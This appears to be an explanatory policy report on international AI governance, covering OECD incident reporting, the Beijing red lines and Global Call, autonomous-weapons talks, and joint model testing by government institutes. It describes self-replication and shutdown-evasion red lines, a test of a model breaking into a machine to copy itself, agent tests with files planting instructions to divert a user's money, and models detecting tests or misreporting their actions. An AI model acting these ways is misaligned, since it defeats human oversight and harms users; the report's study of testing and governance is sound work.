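| Task of the AI system | Content generation; chatbot |
| Level of autonomy | High, if nobody reviewed the images before Grok posted them |
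| Action taken | Restrictions on the feature after a public outcry |

The other 13 fields cover matters such as the industry, the training data and whether several AI systems interacted.

Even with such a well-known case, two honest people could fill in the form differently. A company might choose "intentional misuse", because users requested the images. A victim might add "direct cause", because the system produced them, or "failure to act", because it should have refused. The form allows several answers, so people don't have to pick just one when more than one applies, but this makes the totals harder to interpret. The company and the victim might also disagree about whether the case was serious.

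The name of the AI system, its developer, the date and the country are optional fields. This is reasonable, because a victim may not know which company's model produced an image, and a long list of compulsory questions would discourage people from reporting. But a regulator could receive a valid report without learning which model to investigate. National authorities that use the format can make more fields mandatory, and would need to do so if they wanted to compare models.

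### Who uses the format

The OECD is the main user of the reporting format. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which it still described as a beta version in September 2026, automatically gathers cases from the news and sorts them by many of the format's categories. The OECD encouraged national authorities to test the format, which is non-binding, but no government appears to have adopted it by early December 2026.

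The Grok affair shows that automatic collection can produce duplicate entries and inconsistent classifications. The monitor has at least four entries on the affair, all from January, so anyone adding up entries would count the same episode repeatedly. The 8 January entry, *Grok AI Generates Non-Consensual Sexualized Images*, includes damage to reputation among the harms and lists children and the general public as the people affected. The 21 January entry omits reputation and lists women and children.

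Fixing these errors would improve the OECD's count of incidents but would not give it a failure rate. Aviation regulators can calculate one by dividing accidents by hours flown. The AI form has no field for how many people used a system or how many requests it handled, only a choice of broad levels from "pilot project" to "widespread deployment". Millions of abusive images are an enormous harm in any case, but the form would not show whether they came from one request in ten or one in a thousand. According to the monitor's website, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but that share also depends on how much journalists write about the rest of AI, so it is weak evidence that the technology is becoming safer.

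A monitor based on news coverage will also leave out most of what happens inside AI companies, including the near misses that would be most useful for setting thresholds. The form could record these, but only if somebody submitted them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which compares reporting in nine safety-critical industries, treats whether reporting is compulsory, whether it is anonymous and what happens after a report as separate design choices. The OECD format mostly leaves those choices to governments. Anyone who files a report must also give information about themselves, which could deter employees from reporting their own company unless the authority receiving the report keeps that information confidential.

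### What the OECD could agree on

The OECD does not appear to have recommended any threshold for advanced AI by early December 2026. Its Recommendation on AI, adopted in 2019 and amended in 2024, consists of broad principles and policy advice. The survey was meant to inform discussion and did not commit any government to its findings.

The OECD would normally need all 38 members to agree before it could add a threshold to the Recommendation. A member can abstain and let the others proceed, but the text then does not apply to that member. If the United States abstained, the threshold would not cover the country where most leading Western developers are based, and if it objected, the threshold would not be adopted. The OECD could make a threshold binding by adopting a Decision instead, but governments that hesitate to accept a voluntary threshold are unlikely to accept a binding one.

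China is not a member of the OECD, so it could neither block a threshold nor be bound by one. This makes agreement easier, but American companies could argue against accepting a threshold that ignored Chinese developers. In 2019 the G20, which includes China, based its AI principles on the OECD's, as White & Case's *AI Watch* notes. A threshold could also pass from the OECD to the G20, though the American and Chinese governments would both have to accept it. To be useful, it would have to be specific enough for a model to fail it, which would leave governments less room for interpretation than the 2019 principles did.

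## The campaign for an international agreement on red lines

In March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists drew up a list of things that no AI system should do. Campaigners later took up the idea and asked governments to agree on binding prohibitions by the end of 2026.

### The Beijing statement

The scientists met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which had begun in England the previous October. The Safe AI Forum, a project of the research group FAR.AI, hosted the meeting with the Beijing Academy of AI. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, 24 experts signed the closing statement. They included Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs, and three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize: Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao.

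IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five red lines:

- No AI system should be able to replicate or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and take part.
- None should act to "unduly" increase its own power and influence.
- None should "substantially" increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
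- None should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- None should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

The red line on deception matters because no one can check the other four if a model can recognise a test and hide its abilities. Words like "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" need defined thresholds before anyone can apply them to a real model.

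The signatories proposed that governments register all models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the red lines. International auditors would check each country's rules, and companies from a country that failed the audit would lose access to foreign markets. Similarly, American aviation officials already bar a country's airlines from starting new services to the United States if its safety oversight fails their assessment.

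On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that the officials were enthusiastic but mentions no commitment. 01.AI later joined the Seoul commitments but did not publish a safety framework.

A later IDAIS statement, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, called on developers to demonstrate to their own governments that their systems would not cross the Beijing red lines. The fifth meeting, in London, focused on cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*. Scientists from rival countries can evidently agree on the dangers, but they have no power to commit their governments.

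### The Global Call

On 22 September 2025 Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly in New York. Three non-profit research groups organised it: The Future Society, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA). More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed by then, according to the launch announcement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The signatories included ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. By July 2026 the campaign's website listed more than 300 people and 90 organisations.

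Several employees of the companies that the red lines would restrict signed as individuals, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. Z.ai appears to be the only frontier developer that signed as an organisation. By June 2026 it had not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul, so its signature is weak evidence of what it will do.

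The Call urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make sure the lines are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". That gave them just over fifteen months. The campaign's FAQ describes a more modest goal. By the deadline, either someone would propose a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states would start talks on a treaty. Neither step would put an enforceable rule in place by then.

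The campaign gives examples of possible red lines but does not endorse any particular one. This probably made it easier to collect signatures, because supporters who care mostly about surveillance and those who care mostly about rogue AI can sign the same text, but it also leaves diplomats to settle the hardest disagreements.

### Forbidden uses and forbidden behaviours

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's blog, explains the distinction campaigners draw between red lines on how people use AI and red lines on how AI systems behave. A red line on use forbids people from doing something with a system, even if the system can do it. A red line on behaviour requires developers to build the system so that it will not do something even when a user asks.

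| Danger | As a forbidden use | As a forbidden behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance | Nobody may use AI to watch the public on a large scale | The system refuses to monitor streets or track people |
| Impersonation | Nobody may direct AI to pose as a real person | The system never claims to be human |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Nobody may use AI to develop one | The system refuses every request for help with one |
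| Self-replication | Not applicable | The system cannot copy itself without human approval |
| Evading shutdown | Not applicable | Humans can always switch the system off at once |

A red line on how AI is used would apply to police forces, criminals and armies, whereas a red line on how AI systems behave would mostly apply to the few companies that build frontier models.

#### A model that copies itself

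The Beijing statement and the Global Call both object to systems that are *able* to copy themselves without permission, so a system could cross the line without ever having copied itself. To test for this ability, an evaluator could set up an isolated network with two machines, one that holds the model's files and one that the model has no permission to use. If the model breaks into the second machine, transfers its files and gets the copy running, it has the ability. The evaluator could also give the model an unrelated task and see whether it tries to copy itself unprompted, which would be more alarming.

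A model's ability to copy itself also depends on its surroundings. The same model might be unable to copy itself out of its developer's data centre because it cannot reach its own files there, and the developer could argue that its security keeps the model from crossing the red line. That argument fails for an open model, because anyone, including the model itself if it has internet access, can download its files. A strict reading of the red line would forbid the release of any open model that can rent a server and install software.

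Developers could detect copying from their own logs. A cloud company would see that a customer had started a large program, but might not know which model it was or whether a person had ordered it. The public would probably find out only if the copy did something conspicuous or an employee talked.

No international rule currently governs what happens after an AI model copies itself. A company that made the Seoul commitments would have to stop only if its own thresholds covered copying and its safeguards had failed. Under the Beijing proposals, a national regulator would block the model, and a country that let it run could lose access to foreign markets. But a fine does little good once copies have spread beyond anyone's control. The essay on the OECD's blog therefore argues that developers should have to prove beforehand that a system will not cross the red line.

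The ban on systems that improve themselves is harder to apply because companies already use AI to develop AI. Suppose a research team approves a month-long project in which an AI system makes 1,000 changes to the way its successor learns, and nobody looks at most of the changes. The Beijing wording does not settle whether approving the project counts as "explicit human approval".

#### Cameras in a railway station

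Suppose the police use face recognition to look for an abducted child in a station with 100,000 passengers a day. The software has to examine every face. If it immediately deletes the faces that don't match, the police learn nothing about the other passengers. If it keeps them for a year, the police can trace the movements of anyone who used the station, including people on their way to a protest.

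Most people would accept the first arrangement and call the second mass surveillance, though both use the same cameras and software. A usable red line would need to specify whom the police may search for, how long they may keep the data and who must approve a search. A visitor could count the cameras but not see the storage setting. The police and their supplier would know the setting, and a court or data protection authority with the right to inspect the system could find it out.

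In a country with independent courts, a judge could order the police to delete the data. Elsewhere, the government that broke the rule would also be responsible for enforcing it. This makes surveillance harder to address by treaty than terrorism, which governments generally want to stop.

Suppliers can sometimes set their own limits. In early 2026, according to the campaign's website, Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the US Department of War and refused to lift its limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. But a customer that is refused can look for another supplier.

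### What UNESCO's prohibition changed

Nearly all countries have already agreed that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or for social scoring, which means rating people on their general conduct. The 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted this position in November 2021 in the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. China was among them. The United States was not a member at the time, though it rejoined in 2023 and announced in 2025 that it would leave again.

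The Global Call's website presents the UNESCO Recommendation's ban on mass surveillance as a prohibition that all 193 member states have adopted. This is true, but it makes the ban sound stronger than it is, because UNESCO recommendations are non-binding. Member states are supposed to report on how they carry out the Recommendation, but UNESCO cannot inspect a police database or punish a government. The Recommendation also does not define mass surveillance, so a government can describe its system as ordinary policing.

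There is little sign that the Recommendation has stopped any surveillance of the public. The EU has since banned some forms of social scoring, but the European Commission proposed that ban seven months before UNESCO adopted the Recommendation. The Recommendation's main value for campaigners is that nearly every government has accepted the principle. Those governments would find it awkward to reject it in a treaty, but they could still object to a precise definition, inspections or penalties, which are the parts that would constrain them.

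The campaign also cites the 2005 UN Declaration on Human Cloning, whose history is less encouraging than the campaign suggests. Almost every government opposed cloning babies, but negotiations on a treaty failed because some governments also wanted to ban cloning embryos for research, while others wanted to allow it. The General Assembly then adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. AI negotiations could fail in the same way if governments all oppose a model that spreads out of control but disagree about whether to ban open models that could do so.

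### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have spent much longer discussing one red line, a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, dates the discussions to 2013. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. A group of government experts has led them since 2017. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on states to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026.

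By mid-2026, even supporters of a treaty hoped only to start negotiating one that year. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (2026) described the convention's review conference in November as the chance to do so.

The conference closed in Geneva on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. The convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so a few members can block a decision. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the opponents included the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia, which argued that the existing laws of war were enough. The expert group will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting a text. Governments will not decide whether the text should be binding until it is drafted, fifteen years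 after the discussions began.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate. Both reactions are reasonable. Drafting a text will force governments to argue over wording, including how much human control is enough, but they have already missed the 2026 target for a treaty and have not set a new one.

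Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* suggests that supporters of a treaty outnumber its opponents. Jurist describes the figure more cautiously, as including states that are only open to negotiations. Those states could negotiate by themselves outside the convention. Campaigners against landmines took that route in October 1996, after talks under the same convention had produced a weak result, and governments signed a treaty fourteen months later. The United States, Russia and China have never joined that treaty.

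The Global Call's organisers cite the landmine treaty as proof that smaller countries can act without the great powers. This approach worked fairly well for landmines because every country that stopped laying them made some land safer. Frontier AI is different because most of the developers are in the United States and China. A treaty without those two countries would cover few of the models it was meant to control, unless its members also barred non-compliant foreign models from their markets, as the Beijing statement proposed.

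### The Athens Roundtable

The campaign's most detailed discussion of possible lines took place on 4 December 2025 at the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and the rule of law that was held in London that year. The Future Society organised it with the OECD and UNESCO. The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026) reports that 140 people attended. Of these, 76 experts from 16 countries joined a closed session on red lines. They included people from frontier AI companies and government testing institutes.

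They identified seven areas of unacceptable risk but did not rank them. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* notes that the specific lines had considerable support but not full consensus.

| Area of risk | One line they discussed | One difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation and children's safety | No release of systems with "superhuman persuasion" | Proving that an AI system caused a psychological harm |
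| Loss of control | No system may update itself in real time | Any limit on self-improvement looks arbitrary |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | No answers that help someone develop one | Rivalry between the United States and China |
| Cyberattacks | No models able to communicate through hidden signals | Ordinary monitoring can hardly detect such signals |
| Control of critical infrastructure | AI may recommend an action but not carry it out | Governments fear the cost of adopting AI slowly |
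| Autonomous weapons | A human must confirm every lethal attack | The human may approve attacks without thinking |
| Human rights and justice | AI may not decide criminal sentences | Companies can refuse to explain their systems, citing trade secrets |

The campaign says on its website that six of these concerns came up "independently" at every workshop. But the campaign or its allies arranged those workshops, and many of the topics were already on the campaign's list of examples. The overlap between workshops is useful for planning a negotiation, but it is not good evidence of what governments would accept.

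The participants' advice on diplomacy was more surprising. Ten weeks after the Global Call had asked for an enforceable agreement within fifteen months, they broadly agreed that it would be more realistic to work through existing laws and coalitions than to wait for an ambitious treaty. They suggested several ways to do this:

- Governments could write red lines into their contracts for AI systems and into the rules for particular industries.
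- Legal bodies such as UNCITRAL, the UN commission on trade law, could draft model laws for countries to adapt.
- Courts could interpret the biological, chemical and nuclear weapons treaties as covering help from AI.
- An AI summit could launch a line on a single issue, building on the Seoul commitments.
- Governments could license independent inspectors to test models against official safety limits, and developers that failed could lose their licence to operate.

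Model laws may have the best chance, since a country can adopt one without waiting for others. The plan for the courts has a gap because the Biological Weapons Convention requires states to prohibit their citizens from making such weapons, but a company that releases a chatbot is not making one. A judge would have to decide how much help from the chatbot amounts to a violation, which would again require a threshold.

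### Objections and replies

Critics can fairly complain that many of the proposed lines are too vague to test. The essay on the OECD's blog accepts this about power-seeking, one of the five Beijing lines. It proposes identifying clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable cases, then continuing to narrow the grey area between them. This could work for self-copying, which involves identifiable steps. It works less well for power-seeking, which the essay's example would define roughly as any action that leaves a system much more capable of achieving goals in future. Under that definition, an AI assistant might cross the line by installing a useful program or saving notes for the next day.

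Some systems may also have crossed the lines already. If the Future of Life Institute's account of Anthropic's Mythos is right, the model can write working cyberattacks without human guidance, which puts it at least very close to the Beijing line on cyberattacks. Participants in Athens also observed that AI systems have begun to help improve other AI systems. The Future Society replies that incidents make red lines more credible because they show that the risks are real. That may be so, but it is easier to ban a technology before anyone relies on it. Governments banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies depended on them, under the same convention that now covers the talks on autonomous weapons.

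To enforce the red lines, the campaign proposes a treaty, national regulators with the power to license models and punish companies, and an international technical body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Participants at the Athens session also favoured cryptographic commitments, in which a developer would publish a digital fingerprint of its test results before releasing a model. If the developer later altered the results, they would no longer match the fingerprint, but this check would not reveal whether the original tests were any good. Participants also expected governments and companies to claim exemptions for national security, which could leave military systems outside the rules.

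Even a willing developer may be unable to show that it complies with a red line. The OECD blog essay says that developers of today's large language models probably cannot prove that their systems will never cross one. Nobody fully understands how these models reach their answers, and users keep finding new ways around their safeguards. The essay concludes that developers should change how they build AI so that they can prove it is safe, as a nuclear operator must before switching on a plant.

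This position is coherent, but following it would mean giving up a great deal. If a model wrongly answers one in every 10,000 requests for help with biological weapons and receives 10,000 of them in a year, it will cross the line about once on average. A strict rule would then require the developer to withdraw the model, along with everything useful it does, while a threshold would let regulators consider whether that one answer gave anyone real help.

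Campaigners admit that a bad red line could do more harm than good. In 2019, OpenAI was afraid to release GPT-2, an early language model. *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda from CeSIA, calls that caution reasonable at the time but says that a ban on models at the level of GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, would probably have been a mistake. It recommends concentrating on severe international risks.

Several of the proposals go well beyond that. One example in the OECD blog essay would stop an AI assistant from watching a public street for security, which some doorbell cameras do now. A red line discussed in Athens would deny advanced models access to large financial or cloud services, which would rule out many ordinary business tools. A short list limited to nuclear launches, weapons of mass destruction and uncontrolled self-copying would interfere much less with legitimate uses and probably have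 a better chance of acceptance in Washington and Beijing. Both governments have already said that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### The position in early December 2026

With less than a month left before the Global Call's deadline, governments had not adopted the agreement it demanded, and they do not appear to have begun negotiating one. The campaign had hoped states would endorse some initial red lines at the New Delhi summit in February, but the summit's declaration contained none.

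Some governments moved closer to the campaign's position during the autumn. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. In November several companies signed the Paris Call and promised to build shutdown mechanisms, a commitment similar to one of the campaign's proposed red lines. CeSIA, which had helped to organise the Global Call, said the Paris Call was too weak, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

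On 23 November Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported. Even if governments meet that schedule, the framework could arrive almost eleven months after the Global Call's deadline.

The last 2026 meeting on the Athens participants' list is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The United States is hosting the summit and could block any agreement there. The campaign's website lists JD Vance as a leader who has supported binding international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with his speech in Paris. Two days after the Global Call's launch, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised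 control over AI.

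## Joint testing by government institutes and the International AI Safety Report

Most proposed red lines and capability thresholds depend on testing what a model can do. Two competent laboratories can get different results from the same model, even when they ask it the same questions. Since 2024, institutes from nine countries and the EU have worked on this problem by running tests together.

### One model on both sides of a line

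In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. One of the tests, SQuAD2.0, consists of questions about short passages. Some have no answer in the passage, and a model that invents one loses marks. The scores below, out of 100, come from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The threshold of 80 is hypothetical.

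| Institute | Instructions to the model | Worked examples | Score | Against a threshold of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Basic | None | 73.3 | Below |
| Singapore | Basic | Four | 77.5 | Below |
| US | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning | None | 82.7 | Above |

The British and American institutes estimated their margins of error at less than half a point, so chance does not explain the 9.4-point difference between their results. The American team had spent extra time refining its instructions.

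All three methods were reasonable, and the best one depends on the purpose of the test. A regulator worried about misuse should prefer the American approach, because a determined attacker would also refine the instructions. A company choosing a model for its staff might learn more from the basic version. Even 82.7 may not be the model's highest possible score, since another week of work could have raised it. A threshold for dangerous capabilities would therefore have to specify how much effort testers should put into getting the best performance from a model.

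The institutes also disagreed on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this time for technical reasons. Singapore first measured 89.9%, while the other two ended up with about 95% and 96%. After sharing their code and transcripts, the teams traced the differences to how their programs picked out the model's final answer and how much text they let it write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. With a threshold at 90%, the correction alone would have moved the model from just below it to well above it. If only one institute had run the test, it might not have noticed the error.

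### The network and its new names

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit, to give their governments the technical capacity to test advanced models. At the Seoul summit, Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, announced a network of such institutes, as TIME reported. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

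In San Francisco, the institutes agreed on a mission statement and on six qualities of a good risk assessment. It should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible, according to the launch fact sheet from NIST (2024), the US standards agency. Reproducibility is the easiest of these to check, because another laboratory can repeat the work.

The two founding institutes changed their names within a year. In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, Britain's became the AI Security Institute. The British government said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department told it to assess national-security risks and foreign AI systems, and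 to guard against foreign regulation that burdens American technology.

The network dropped "safety" from its name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes this as a change of mandate as well as name. Britain became coordinator for 2026. CAISI hosted the meeting, and NIST (2026) said it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. The narrower mission probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay, but it also gave members less reason to discuss what governments should do about a bad test result.

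### The joint exercises

| Exercise | Institutes | Models | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, October–November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Mathematics, reading comprehension, and general knowledge in 14 languages |
| Second, first published February 2025 | Singapore, Japan and the UK (leading), Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea | Two open models | Harmful requests in ten languages |
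| Third, published July 2025 | The same nine, led by Singapore and the UK | Two models as agents and two as judges; two more for cybersecurity | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; hacking puzzles |
| Bilateral, June 2026 | Singapore and South Korea | Three agents | Twelve routine tasks involving sensitive data |

The United States chaired the network at its launch but did not take part in the second or third exercise, though one test in the third used American code.

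In the first exercise, Llama did much better in English than in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, so the second tested whether models' safeguards also vary by language. According to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the institutes used both people and an AI model to judge the answers. They recommended checking how much an AI judge's verdicts change with the choice of model, the wording of its instructions and the language.

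#### Agents, fraud and data leaks

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the third and largest exercise, which tested agents that use tools such as email. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as creating a fake identity. Others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's money to someone else. To pass, an agent had to avoid the harm without refusing harmless requests.

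The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%. In the second exercise, which tested only conversation, the highest pass rates were about 99%. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the difference in pass rates is only weak evidence that agents are less safe than chatbots.

The results are more useful as evidence about scoring. In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the two AI judges disagreed with human annotators about 23% and 28% of the time on average. In some tasks an agent began a malicious job and then stopped to ask a question. The annotators failed it because it had already partly complied, while some AI judges passed it because it had not finished.

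Suppose human annotators pass an agent on 46 of 100 tasks, and an AI judge disagrees with them on 23. If the judge is more lenient in every disagreement, it passes the agent on 69. Under a rule that agents must pass at least 60% of the tasks, the agent would then meet the threshold only if the AI judge did the marking.

The annotators also disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. The report's Canadian and French chapters give different English pass rates for the same model, 57% and 60%.

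In Farsi, both models resisted hidden instructions better than in English. The Canadian institute, which analysed these results, attributed this to weaker ability, as the models often failed to run the tools they needed to cause harm. The institute therefore expects them to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable. A good safety score for one model may be a poor guide to the safety of the next.

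#### Hacking puzzles

For the cybersecurity part, the UK, the EU and Australia ran two open models on 119 puzzles, normally ten times each, changing one setting at a time. Most changes had little effect, far less than the choice of puzzles. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference, and only one of the two models got worse at higher "temperature", which makes a model's output more random.

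This seems to contradict the first exercise, where small differences in method had large effects. One likely reason is that the cybersecurity teams started with the same set-up, whereas the 2024 teams made many choices separately. The models were also fairly weak, and better instructions do not help much when a model is far from being able to solve a puzzle.

The finding on computation already looks dated. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, but British researchers later found that larger token budgets raise success rates on cyber tasks. An institute that kept the old limit could underestimate a newer model's abilities.

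The way testers count repeated attempts can matter even more. On about half of the 79 puzzles in the easier set, the models succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a puzzle each time, and the attempts are independent, its average score is 30%. Its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is

1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 0.97, or 97%

A company can use the average to judge how reliable the model is, but the 97% matters more to an attacker who can keep trying. If the threshold were 50%, the model would be below it on the average and far above it at 97%.

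Some failures were the testers' fault. One puzzle gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of one agent's ten attempts to fail. Signs of trouble in the test environment, such as missing files, appeared in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. These problems could have made the scores too low, although more capable models might have found a way around them.

### What the institutes agreed in 2026

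Singapore and South Korea continued the work on agents in 2026. They designed the scenarios together, but each built its own version of the test environment to see whether the differences affected the findings. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the three agents completed every task both correctly and safely. Some agents' claims did not match their actions, and the AI judges did not always interpret the criteria as intended.

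The two institutes also accounted for agents that look safe because they are incompetent. If an agent never sends an email, it cannot leak a password in one, so the judges mark that criterion "not applicable" and leave it out of the safety score. But an agent that reaches only two of ten risky steps and handles both safely would then score 100%, while one that reaches all ten and handles nine safely would score 90%. The institutes therefore also record how often a criterion did not apply.

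In July 2026, the whole network published its first agreed guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It is for outside evaluators who run existing tests and score the answers by computer. The guidance developed from the San Diego meeting, where members agreed on eight principles, such as setting clear objectives and reporting uncertainty, and listed five open questions in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. It also builds on American draft guidance, so the United States has had considerable influence on the network's methods despite missing two exercises.

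The guidance directly addresses the disagreement over SQuAD2.0. Evaluators comparing models should score the answers in the same way, but they may give each model different instructions to find the best it can do, and they should record what they tried. The American and British teams could both have followed this advice and still reported 82.7 and 73.3, but readers would have known why the figures differed.

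The guidance also recommends that evaluators refine their instructions on one set of questions and report results on another, so that they do not tailor the instructions to the questions used for the results. It suggests using 70–80% of the questions for refinement as a starting point. With a 200-question test, that could leave 50 for the final result. If the model gets 70% of those right, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, compared with about 6 if all 200 were used. A small test can therefore be too imprecise to show whether a model is above or below a threshold, even when evaluators run it correctly.

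The guidance excludes the tests that matter most for severe risk: trials that measure how much a model helps people, tests of agents or safeguards, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It also does not cover how to interpret results. An institute could follow it fully and still not know whether a model had crossed OpenAI's or Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons.

The network has therefore produced a loose common standard for one kind of test. A car crash test specifies the barrier, the speed and the dummy, but the guidance lets evaluators choose their own questions, so two institutes could both comply and still reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). IDinsight (2026) reported that the UN's scientific panel has found a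 lack of solid methods for testing several agents together.

Agreeing on test questions would be harder for weapons than for mathematics. If the institutes published a detailed test on pathogens, attackers could learn from it and developers could train their models on the answers. Canada's institute favours openness about methods but would withhold such sensitive material. Members could share it privately, but governments outside the network would have to trust results they could not reproduce.

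### Access to models

The institutes can test an open model whenever they like. To test a closed model before its release, they usually need the developer's cooperation. Singapore has arranged this through memorandums of understanding, which rely on the companies' goodwill. It signed one with Microsoft in June 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*) and one with Anthropic in October (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*). The EU is in a stronger position because its AI Act gives it the legal power to demand access.

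A developer's own government can also obstruct testing by foreign institutes. The Trump administration asked companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Britain's institute new models before release, but later reversed the decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. Britain has one of the most experienced institutes and is a close American ally, so smaller members can hardly count on better treatment.

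When institutes do get access, they can produce important evidence. On 2 December 2026, CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had also carried out original security research on their own, which testers had not seen before. But the terms of access matter. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to ensure that outside evaluators' access yields useful results. For example, testing a model for a few days with its safeguards on would reveal little about what it could do for someone who had removed them.

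China is outside the network. Chinese institutions set up their own body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, around the time of the Paris summit. Members of the network can still download and test China's open models. CAISI tested DeepSeek's in 2025 and concluded that they lagged behind American models in performance and security. The Chinese government had no part in designing those tests and has little reason to accept the results. A threshold that covered both American and Chinese companies would need a method that both governments helped choose.

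### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report reviews research on the most capable general-purpose AI. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and Chinese experts take part. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second on 3 February 2026.

More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. About 30 countries, together with the UN, the EU and the OECD, nominated an advisory panel that commented on drafts, but Bengio and the writers had the final say. Governments therefore could not weaken an unwelcome finding, but they have not endorsed the findings either. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports line by line. China nominated a member of the advisory panel for the 2026 edition, while the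 United States, which had taken part in the first edition, declined to back the second.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a model will perform in real use. Models have become better at detecting tests and exploiting loopholes in them, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed. The network advises evaluators to report any sign that a model has detected a test, but warns that a model may detect one without any mention of it in the output.

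On thresholds, the 2026 edition mostly describes the companies' own safety frameworks and does not propose a threshold itself. Several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. These developers treat the threshold as crossed until they have good evidence otherwise, which is sensible when a measurement is imprecise.

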